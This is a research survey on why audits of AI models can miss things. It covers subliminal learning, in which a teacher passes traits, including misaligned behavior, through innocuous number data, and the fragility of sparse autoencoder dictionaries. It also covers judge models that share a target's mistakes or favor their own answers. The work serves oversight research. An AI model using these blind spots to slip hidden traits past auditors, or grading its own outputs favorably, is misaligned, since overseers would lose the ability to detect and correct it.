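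The student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They also found it when the teacher was fine-tuned instead of prompted, when it wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misaligned behavior instead of a favorite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to predict the outputs of a random network with 420 parameters. A student acquired some of this ability from the teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

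Nief and colleagues measured how strong the effect is and how easily it disappears. In one series with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from a baseline of 8.9% to 50.4%. It reached 97.9% when the system prompt introduced the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing. But when the student trained with Qwen's usual system prompt and the test left it out, the share never exceeded about 13%. The researchers trained the students with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to them. The effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the results for GPT models have the same limits.

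### Searching the numbers for the trait

Attempts to find the trait by reading the numbers have failed. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that Cloud and colleagues tried asking judge models to examine the data and placing hundreds or thousands of examples in a model's prompt to see whether it could identify the trait. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the signal, so an observer that only counts numbers would discard what the student learns from.

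Hadley and Gultepe then ran a test that comes close to using a reader model. Their reader was the unmodified base model of both teacher and student, either Gemma 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged its activations over 512 answers from a teacher with a favorite animal and, separately, over 512 from a teacher without one. The difference between the averages was unrelated to the animal's direction in activation space, and adding it to the model's activations didn't make the model prefer the animal. An average is a crude summary, and the researchers didn't test a dictionary of latents. Still, if sharing a base model were enough to make the trait readable, this test would have had a good chance of showing it.

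Hadley and Gultepe had more success with gradients, which show how the activations would have to change to make the numbers more likely. For Gemma, the gradients pointed partly towards the right animal when the researchers had created the teacher's preference by adding a *steering vector* to its activations. The signal was weaker for Llama, and neither model showed it when they had used a prompt instead. They acknowledge that they would probably have missed the signal if they hadn't already known which directions to check.

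The information is nevertheless in the data, as Hu and colleagues showed. Let s* be the teacher's system prompt and p(y | x, s) the probability that the base model gives answer y to question x under system prompt s. The average loss L(s) measures how badly the model predicts the teacher's answers when it has the prompt s:

L(s) = E[−log p(y | x, s)] = C + E[KL(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s))]

Here C doesn't depend on s, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The true prompt therefore gives the lowest loss, and almost surely no other prompt matches it. With unlimited unfiltered data and the teacher's base model, an auditor could in principle try every possible prompt and keep the one with the lowest loss.

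Hu and colleagues approximate this search with a method called SALVE. They freeze the base model, replace its system prompt with 128 trainable vectors, and adjust the vectors until the model best predicts the numbers. They then ask the model to repeat its system prompt in words, one sentence at a time, and keep the sentences that lower the loss most. In 18 of 20 runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the recovered prompt named the teacher's animal. The recovered prompts had an average loss of 0.437, compared with 0.410 for the true prompt and 0.516 for Qwen's usual one.

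For comparison, GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after seeing examples of the data and the scores of earlier proposals. It never named the animal in 20 runs. For the cat data, its best prompt described "a strict numeric puzzle solver", which is roughly what an ordinary judge would report about lists of numbers.

SALVE also recovered the animal in the teacher's prompt from numbers that had barely changed the preferences of students based on Llama 3. Data can therefore contain a trace of a trait even when the student trained on it barely picks up that trait.

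### The shared base model

Subliminal learning works most consistently when the teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. Adding such a vector to a model usually helped it predict number sequences that the same model had written with the corresponding trait. But adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's sequences. The association between an animal and certain numbers evidently differs between models.

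Hadley and Gultepe suspected that the association comes from accidental structure in the weights. They added random noise to the weights of the base model before making the teacher and student from it. If the link between animals and numbers were based on meaning, like the link between cats and nine lives, noise should have weakened it. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. This fits the observation that a different model seldom picks up the trait, though it doesn't prove that accidental structure is the only cause.

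Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the shared starting point. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarize it as follows: one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. A simplified version shows why. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's trait be a small change δ to those weights. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by about ηJᵀJδ. The component of this change along the teacher's own change is

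δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

which can't be negative. It is positive whenever the trait has any first-order effect on these outputs, even if the outputs are only numbers. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different J, and most of the gap between its outputs and the teacher's would have nothing to do with the trait. The argument would then guarantee nothing.

The theorem covers one small step near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that a whole training run stays aligned once the teacher has moved far away. Experiments also show that a shared base model isn't sufficient. Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning in language models when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of an optimizer that rescales each weight's updates.

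Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a much simpler network, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyzes. The network has one set of outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and a second set with no task. The teacher is trained on digits. The student starts with the same weights and is trained only to copy the teacher's second set of outputs on images of random noise. It learns to recognize digits without training on any digit images or labels. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) follows this experiment over many training steps and attributes the transfer to an alignment of gradients that persists beyond the first step.

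A shared base model isn't always necessary either. Hu and colleagues used a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They favored pairs that the model ranked more decisively when instructed to be sycophantic, or to be evil. The chosen pairs had no apparent connection to those instructions, but training on them shifted unrelated models, including Llama and Qwen, towards the instructed trait. SALVE could often recover a description of the trait using these other models.

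### Learning from a text and reading it

A student from the target's own family can pick up what others miss, but an auditor may not get the same advantage by choosing a reader from that family, because a student and a reader process the text very differently. Training makes thousands of small changes to the student's weights, so a faint tendency that recurs across the data can add up. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding by Simon Schrodi and colleagues that most of the transfer depends on a small set of tokens, at positions where teachers with different traits would have made different predictions. A reader's weights stay fixed, so a faint tendency doesn't accumulate unless the auditor's method adds it up across examples. Sharing a base model didn't reveal the trait when Cloud and colleagues put the examples in a model's prompt, or when Hadley and Gultepe examined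 the parent's activations.

The student doesn't describe the data either. It starts to prefer owls, and the auditor discovers this only by asking it about animals. An auditor with access to the teacher could ask the teacher instead. Training a student is more useful when the auditor has only a dataset of doubtful origin, or doesn't know which trait to ask about.

Egan and colleagues address the second problem by treating the changes in weights as the observation. They have one teacher generate datasets for several tasks and fine-tune the same base model separately on each. The part of the change that serves a task varies between datasets, while the part that carries the trait should stay nearly constant. If Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance matrix of the changes, their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

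S⁻¹Δ̄

which favors directions in which the datasets agree. When they exaggerated this direction in a student, it began to mention the teacher's favorite animal in answers to unrelated prompts. The method always returns some direction, so the auditor has to check whether it corresponds to a trait. It also requires the base model's weights and several training runs.

Subliminal learning shows that two sets of outputs can differ in an important way while judges that read them report nothing relevant. It doesn't show how often this happens with the behaviors auditors usually look for. The experimenters chose number sequences because their content is unrelated to the trait, whereas a reader can normally recognize a flattering or dangerous answer from its wording. The clearest risk is to developers who train new models on such data after an observer has found nothing wrong with it.

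A judge can also pass a hidden trait to the model it scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model acquired a trait of its judge even though it trained only on its own outputs, scored by that judge. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference between this judge's scores and those of a judge without the trait. A developer who reuses an observer's scores as training rewards could therefore pass on a trait that nobody had noticed in the observer.

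## Same reader, different dictionary

An auditor who has chosen a reader model still has to choose a dictionary for its activations. The choice would hardly matter if training always recovered the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained several autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

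### Training the same dictionary twice

Two dictionaries can contain the same latents in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired up the latents. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Each latent has one direction in the encoder, which detects a property, and another in the decoder, which helps to rebuild the activation, so they computed one pairing from the encoder directions and another from the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7, an angle of about 46° or less.

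For Pythia 160M, a small open model, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents shared 30%. The matching rule doesn't explain these low figures, because taking each latent's nearest neighbor gave almost the same result. Adding dictionaries trained with other seeds raised the share of matched latents slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight, and the trend suggested that some never would.

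The overlap shrank as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active per token, and it rose with longer training. TopK dictionaries, which keep the K largest entries at each token, overlapped less than ReLU dictionaries, which set negative entries to zero and use a penalty to encourage sparsity. Earlier studies had found an overlap of more than 90% between smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2. An auditor who switches to a larger dictionary to widen the hypothesis space may therefore get one whose contents depend more on the seed.

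Many of the unshared latents are meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to predict which passages activate it. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Latents that recurred across more seeds scored higher on average, but one with no counterpart scored 0.87. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent it was paired with in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words.

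Suppose an audit with one seed reports ten differences, each suggested by a single latent. If those latents are typical and the overlap is 30%, a dictionary trained with a new seed will contain close counterparts of about three. The second audit could still recover some of the other seven differences, because the reader's activations are the same and other latents may respond to the same answers. Paulo and Belrose compared directions rather than audit reports, so the share of findings that would recur is unknown. Findings about rare behaviors are probably the least likely to recur, because the least active latents most often lacked counterparts, although some very active ones lacked them too.

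A finding that doesn't recur with a new seed may still be true, since the judge has checked it against the texts. There is more reason to doubt what the first audit did not find, since a behavior may be missing from the report only because no latent happened to form for it. Running both dictionaries improves the audit with little extra compute, because the reader has to process each text only once. At 30% overlap, the pair contains 1.7 times as many distinct latents as either dictionary alone. Jiang and colleagues list pooling several autoencoders as a possible extension of their method.

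Agreement between two dictionaries is weaker evidence if they started from the same weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in its original Gemma Scope collection used the same random seed.

### Assumptions built into a dictionary

The type of autoencoder also limits which properties can have a latent. In a ReLU dictionary, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space and inactive on the other. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant in which each latent has a learned threshold. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that both types therefore work well only for concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else.

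Suppose a reader represents confidence along a single direction, with hesitant answers at 1, moderately confident ones at 2 and certain ones at 3. A latent that is active above 1.5 responds to both moderately confident and certain answers, and no single threshold isolates the moderately confident ones. Now suppose one model is moderately confident in 70 of 100 answers, another is certain in 70 of 100, and both are hesitant in the rest. The latent is active in 70 answers from each model, so an audit that relies on it would miss the difference. A second latent with a threshold of 2.5 would reveal it, but training may not produce one.

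TopK dictionaries have a different limitation because they allow the same number of active latents at every token, although some concepts need one dimension and others, such as a role-playing story, may need many. In tests on synthetic data, Hindupur and colleagues found large reconstruction errors for concepts with more dimensions than K. The dictionary can also miss a faint property when K other latents are stronger at that token.

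Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, in which a latent's value depends on the squared distance

‖x − wᵢ‖²

between the activation x and a learned point wᵢ. In the confidence example, a latent centered on 2 could respond to moderate confidence alone. SpaDE recovered concepts that the usual types missed in synthetic data, in a small language model trained on formal languages and in an image model. None of these tests used chat text, so it is unclear how many of the behaviors that matter to auditors have such awkward shapes.

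The text used to train a dictionary also matters. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024), Goodfire's researchers reported that a dictionary trained only on chats had learned a surprisingly broad range of concepts, including clusters of latents for biomedicine, physics and programming. Narrower training text has clearer drawbacks. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, one person's set of dictionaries for a 2026 model, used only text about coding. According to its documentation, an earlier version with less of this coding training reconstructed the model's thinking text better.

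A dictionary's makers may also have designed it for something other than auditing. Goodfire wanted to steer Llama, that is, to change what the model writes by strengthening or weakening a latent. McGrath and colleagues found that relatively small, sparse dictionaries worked best for this, but expected larger ones to be better for classification, which is what an auditor does when labeling answers with the dictionary.

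### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* occurs when a larger dictionary has several specific latents in place of a smaller dictionary's general one. For example, a latent for apologies might split into four, for apologies about delays, mistakes, refusals and misunderstandings. Suppose the target apologizes in 12% of its answers and the comparison model in 4%, divided equally among the four kinds. The general latent shows a difference of 0.08, but each specific latent shows 3% against 1%, a difference of only 0.02. Jiang and colleagues' method has a cutoff of 0.03, so an audit with the larger dictionary no longer reports the apologies, even though that dictionary describes them more precisely.

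In *feature absorption*, a general latent does not activate in cases that a more specific latent covers. Paulo and Belrose cite an example from David Chanin and colleagues, in which a latent for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent.

Training can favor this because it encourages sparsity by penalizing the sum of the latents' values. Let g and s be perpendicular directions of length 1, for "starts with L" and "lion", and let the activation for "lion" be g + s. With a separate latent for each direction, both take the value 1, so the penalty is 2. A single latent pointing along g + s takes the value √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41, and both solutions rebuild the activation perfectly. The single latent works for every occurrence of "lion", since the word always starts with L, and the general latent remains available for other words.

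Anyone who uses the general latent to check for words starting with L gets a false "absent" for "lion". The same can happen with behaviors. Suppose the target gives medical advice in 30 of 100 answers. Ten are general, and the other 20 concern ten different drugs, with two answers each. The comparison model gives only ten general answers. If a latent for each drug has absorbed "medical advice", the counts are as follows:

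| Latent | Target | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0 |
| Each of the ten drugs | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 | +0.02 |

No difference reaches the cutoff, so the audit reports nothing, although the target gives medical advice three times as often.

This example assumes that the general latent does not activate in any of the 20 answers. But an answer about a drug also contains words such as "doctor" or "symptoms". The method takes each latent's maximum over all tokens, so one such word could be enough to activate the general latent. Absorption is therefore most harmful when a behavior appears in only a few tokens.

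Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that absorption makes latents imperfect labelers. A larger dictionary may worsen the problem. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents trained on the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers replaced the model's activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. The larger dictionary gave less stable results for the outputs of the attention layers, and they suggested splitting and absorption as possible causes. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of absorption in their own dictionaries, although the available test was mostly used on a different part of the network.

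### Missing and unreliable labels

A latent is of no use to an auditor who has no label for it, even if it responds to exactly the right behavior. Jiang and colleagues found no description for 4,015 of the 65,536 latents in Goodfire's dictionary, and suggest this may be because Goodfire removed "a significant portion of harmful features".

That may explain only some of the missing descriptions. McGrath and colleagues put the removals at about 3.5% of the dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, or roughly 2,300 latents, including *dead* latents, which almost never activate. About 1,700 of the missing descriptions would then have some other cause. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the company removed about 30%, again including dead latents.

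The removals are reasonable for a steering product, since a customer could otherwise strengthen a harmful feature. Goodfire says it filtered out categories including harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviors. McGrath and colleagues write that most of the harmful features in these models concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content, which reflected part of the chat data. But an auditor looking for harm needs these latents more than any others, so even a loss of 3.5% could matter a lot.

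Suppose a target describes violent crimes in graphic detail in 6% of its answers and the comparison model never does. With a complete dictionary, a latent for such descriptions would show a difference of 0.06 and lead to a hypothesis, which the judge would confirm. Without that latent, the method has to rely on other latents that respond to the same passages, perhaps one for vivid sensory detail and one for police work. The report might state that the target "uses more vivid descriptions". The judge would confirm this too, because it is true, but readers would not learn about the violence.

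If a supplier has withheld only a latent's label, the auditor can write a new one from the passages that activate the latent, but not if the latent itself is missing. Goodfire says on the model card for its Llama 3.3 70B autoencoder that it removed toxic features before release and that safety researchers can ask for access to them. An auditor who can't get them could give a judge model a list of known harms to check for directly.

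The remaining labels vary in quality, so an auditor might want to keep only the latents with the best ones. The usual way to score a label is the prediction test that Paulo and Belrose used. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined how stable such scores are. They took about 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied the text collection, the sample of passages, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. They then calculated

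ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

where σ²_between is the variance due to lasting differences between latents and σ²_within is the variance in the same latent's score from one condition to another. The result is close to 1 if each latent keeps its score and close to 0 if the scores mostly reflect the conditions.

For the prediction test, the most stable of the four scoring methods they tried, the results for the two models were:

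| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Text collection | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Sample of passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Drawing a new sample of passages from the same collection was enough to change the ranking of latents. The top ten of 250 latents from one sample overlapped with the top ten from another about as little as two random lists of ten would, which is 0.4 latents on average. An auditor who kept only the best-scoring latents would therefore keep a different set each time. This instability doesn't show up in average scores. Pythia's average on the prediction test stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four text collections.

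The scores are also a poor guide to choosing a dictionary. Across both models and all four scoring methods, the type of autoencoder accounted for at most 11% of the variance, less than the other choices combined. The study covered one layer of each model and used a single model for scoring. A latent may score differently on a new collection of text because it specializes in one kind of text. The labels stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed, so the results cast more doubt on the scores than on the labels.

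### Which dictionaries are public

Researchers have trained dictionaries on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but an outside auditor can't run those models as readers. The main public collections are for models with open weights. Goodfire published its Llama dictionaries, and Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* in December 2025 (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Alibaba's Qwen Team followed with *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

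| Collection | Reader models | Layers | Version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 50 | Chat |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | All | Base and chat |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | All | Six base, one chat |

The last column matters because a base model hasn't had the training that turns it into an assistant, so its dictionary may have fewer latents for habits such as refusing a request or offering further help.

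Beyond these three collections, Neuronpedia, an online catalog of dictionaries, lists some for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. An auditor can also train a new dictionary, but the resources needed vary widely. He et al. used 14 graphics processors for their dictionaries for three small Qwen3 models, whereas Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2.

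An outside auditor who uses a public dictionary to examine a closed model from 2026 has to read its answers through a different model, often an older one. Jiang and colleagues, for example, read answers from GPT-5 and Grok-4, both released in 2025, through Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024. Newer reader models with good dictionaries may not arrive quickly. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that it had given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders.

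## Judges that share the target's mistakes

A judge model works directly from the target's text, so it needs no dictionary and has no missing latents, but its own knowledge limits what it can detect. An auditor who asks a judge whether an answer is correct usually has no reference answer to give it, since writing one by hand would defeat the purpose of using a judge. The judge therefore has to compare the answer with the one it would have given.

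Suppose the target gives naphthalene's melting point as 110 °C, when the true value is 80 °C. A judge that has learned the true value marks this wrong, but one that learned 110 °C from the same faulty web page marks it right, however clear its instructions are. This second judge shares the target's false belief, where a model's "belief" means the answer it gives the highest probability. A judge with a different false belief, such as 95 °C, would still reject the answer, so the greatest risk comes from mistakes the judge and the target share.

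### Measuring shared mistakes

Raw agreement between two models says little about their mistakes, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors are both right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that corrects for this, which they named CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

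κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two models would pick the same option on a multiple-choice question if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For each question, this chance is found by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding the products.

The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same quality would reach. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has n options, then

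c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(n − 1)

The first term is the chance that both pick the correct option. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong one, assuming each model's errors are spread evenly over the n − 1 wrong options. The denominator of κ, 1 − c_exp, is the most by which agreement could exceed c_exp. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum.

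For example, let two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and let each give the right answer an average probability of 0.8. Then c_exp = 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653. If the models are completely certain of every answer, each is right on 80 questions. Say that both are right on 68, each is right alone on 12, and both are wrong on the remaining 8, where they choose the same wrong option 7 times. They agree on 75 questions, so c_obs is 0.75 and

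κ = (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28

Unrelated models would share only one or two wrong answers, compared with seven here.

An older measure, error consistency, would count all eight joint failures as agreement, including the one where the models chose different wrong options. CAPA doesn't count that one, which suits auditing because a judge with a different wrong answer can still catch the target's error. But CAPA also depends on how certain the models are. Two identical models that assign a probability of 0.8 to the right option and 0.2 to the same wrong option on every question would have a c_obs of 0.68 and a κ of only 0.08.

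### Similar models get higher scores

Goel and colleagues tested whether a judge's similarity to a model affects how it marks that model's answers. They used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard problems in 14 fields, and put each question to 39 models twice, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's similarity to nine judges. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing a reference answer.

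Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models deserve high scores and also resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

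Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer candidates with skills like their own. But a judge could produce the same pattern without any preference. If it marks an answer right whenever the answer matches its own belief, its score for a model is the rate at which the two agree. The study also can't show that similarity causes the higher scores. That would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

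Shared mistakes are common even among models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, and then used a regression to estimate what raises that rate:

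| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Rate expected by chance | 12.7% | 33% |
| Effect of the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of the same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Effect of both being more accurate than average by one standard deviation | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

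On Helm, high accuracy matters about six times as much as a shared developer. Some pairs of models make the same mistakes for no known reason. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the two models.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, particularly among models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

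Some of this trend may come from the questions. As models improve, they stop missing the easy ones. The questions they still miss include some with a very tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key, and good models would tend to choose the same answer on those. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. But Goel's team found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the trend.

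### When the target is more capable than the judge

A judge overrates a model when both make the same mistake and underrates it when only the judge is wrong. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. These judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

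Both errors follow from simple counting. A judge of this kind marks an answer right if it matches its own, so

judged score − true score = (share of questions with the same wrong answer) − (share that only the target gets right)

A weak target seldom knows something that the judge doesn't, so the first term is usually larger. With a strong target, the second term dominates. In the following invented example, the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions:

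| | Weaker target | Stronger target |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 79 |
| Only the target right | 2 | 16 |
| Same wrong answer | 10 | 3 |
| True score | 50 | 95 |
| Judged score | 58 | 82 |

The true gap between the targets is 45 points, but the judge reports 24. Its individual verdicts on the stronger target are even less reliable. It rejects 42 of the weaker target's answers, 40 of which are wrong. It rejects 18 of the stronger target's answers, but only 2 of these are wrong, and it accepts the target's other 3 errors. An auditor who began checking these 18 rejections would mostly find gaps in the judge's knowledge, and might reasonably stop before finding either real error.

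If a new model no longer repeats a widespread misconception but the older model judging it still does, the judge may report that the new model makes more factual errors than its predecessor.

Judges do not always have to know the answer in advance, because checking a proof can be easier than finding one, and a judge with tools can run code or look up a source. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested this by inserting 357 errors into 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 detected 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.9%. The choice of model affected detection more than anything else they varied.

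Tools helped where they supplied something the model lacked. Letting Claude run code and read files raised its detection of numerical errors in astrophysics from 79% to 91%. A system that always retrieved the cited papers caught 47% of misrepresented citations, while no other system caught more than 27%. On the machine-learning papers, retrieval gave no clear advantage, apparently because the models already knew that literature better. An auditor can therefore use tools to make up for some of a judge's missing knowledge, but only for claims that a tool can check.

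### Self-preference

The overlap in beliefs should be greatest when a model judges its own answers. Many studies have reported that judges show *self-preference*, rating their own outputs more favorably than the outputs deserve, and that they similarly favor models from the same family. The size of this effect matters because developers often use their own models to audit their next ones.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with the average rank it got from the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, the comparison doesn't penalize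 a model for correctly preferring its own good work.

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges normally couldn't see which model wrote each answer, and showing them reduced the gap slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the list of grading criteria made little difference. In simulated consultations with patients, the average gap was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

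Whether a model appears to favor its own answers depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. It is also unclear whose rankings were better, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. A model that wrongly considers one drug the best treatment will recommend it as an author and approve of it as a judge. This would count as self-preference here, although the author and the judge are making the same mistake.

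Judges may also favor answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of older open models judge pairs of answers, with a larger and a smaller model in each family so that no judge saw its own text. Support for a family's answers was 6.7 percentage points higher from judges in that family than from other judges. Judges also found their own family's text easier to predict, giving each token about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though this does not prove that familiarity caused the effect.

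Much of the self-preference that earlier studies measured may not be a preference for the judge's own answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a different model and asked the judge to choose again. If the judge had favored its own answer, its support for the worse answer should have dropped after the swap. Mostly it didn't, and its support for the substitute accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gave its own worse answers to general instructions a 39% chance of winning, but only 7 percentage points of this were specific to its own answers.

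This is only partly reassuring for an auditor, because the judge still endorsed many bad answers. It couldn't tell which answer was better on questions it had gotten wrong itself. Replacing it with an equally weak judge from another company would not fix that.

The remainder also seems to be larger for some capable models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it was 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 3 points for Qwen2.5-3B. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests, then checked their answers by running the programs. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had. Good programmers make subtler errors, so the study also compared programs of similar difficulty. The ratio was still about 14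 in the hardest group, but it fell to 7 and then to 0 in the two easiest. GPT-5 was nevertheless the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a less biased judge could easily have missed more errors.

### Self-preference in safety evaluations

When judges look for harmful or unwanted behavior, the bias is often small:

- *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) uses four judges to score misaligned behavior and leaves out a model's judgments of itself. Including them would have changed the verdict on 6 of 318 runs and left the ranking of models the same.
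- *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents recognize when they should not act. GPT-5.5 scored 52.6% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 51.2% with a Claude judge and 55.2% with the open model GLM-5.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, found no strong sign that judges were more lenient with their own families.
- *Remembered as Brief* (2026) checked whether answers left out critical information. GPT-5.6 Luna found 62% of the critical items in answers from its relative GPT-6 Luna, while a Qwen judge found 82%. The GPT judge was stricter with every model, but most of all with its own family.

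The main exception concerns psychological safety. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), Gemini gave its own replies an average score of 4.14, while GPT-5 and Claude gave them 3.16. Gemini was also lenient in general, flagging 9.7% of the replies to people in crisis as failures, compared with Claude's 30.8%. An audit with Gemini as its only judge would have made the models look far safer.

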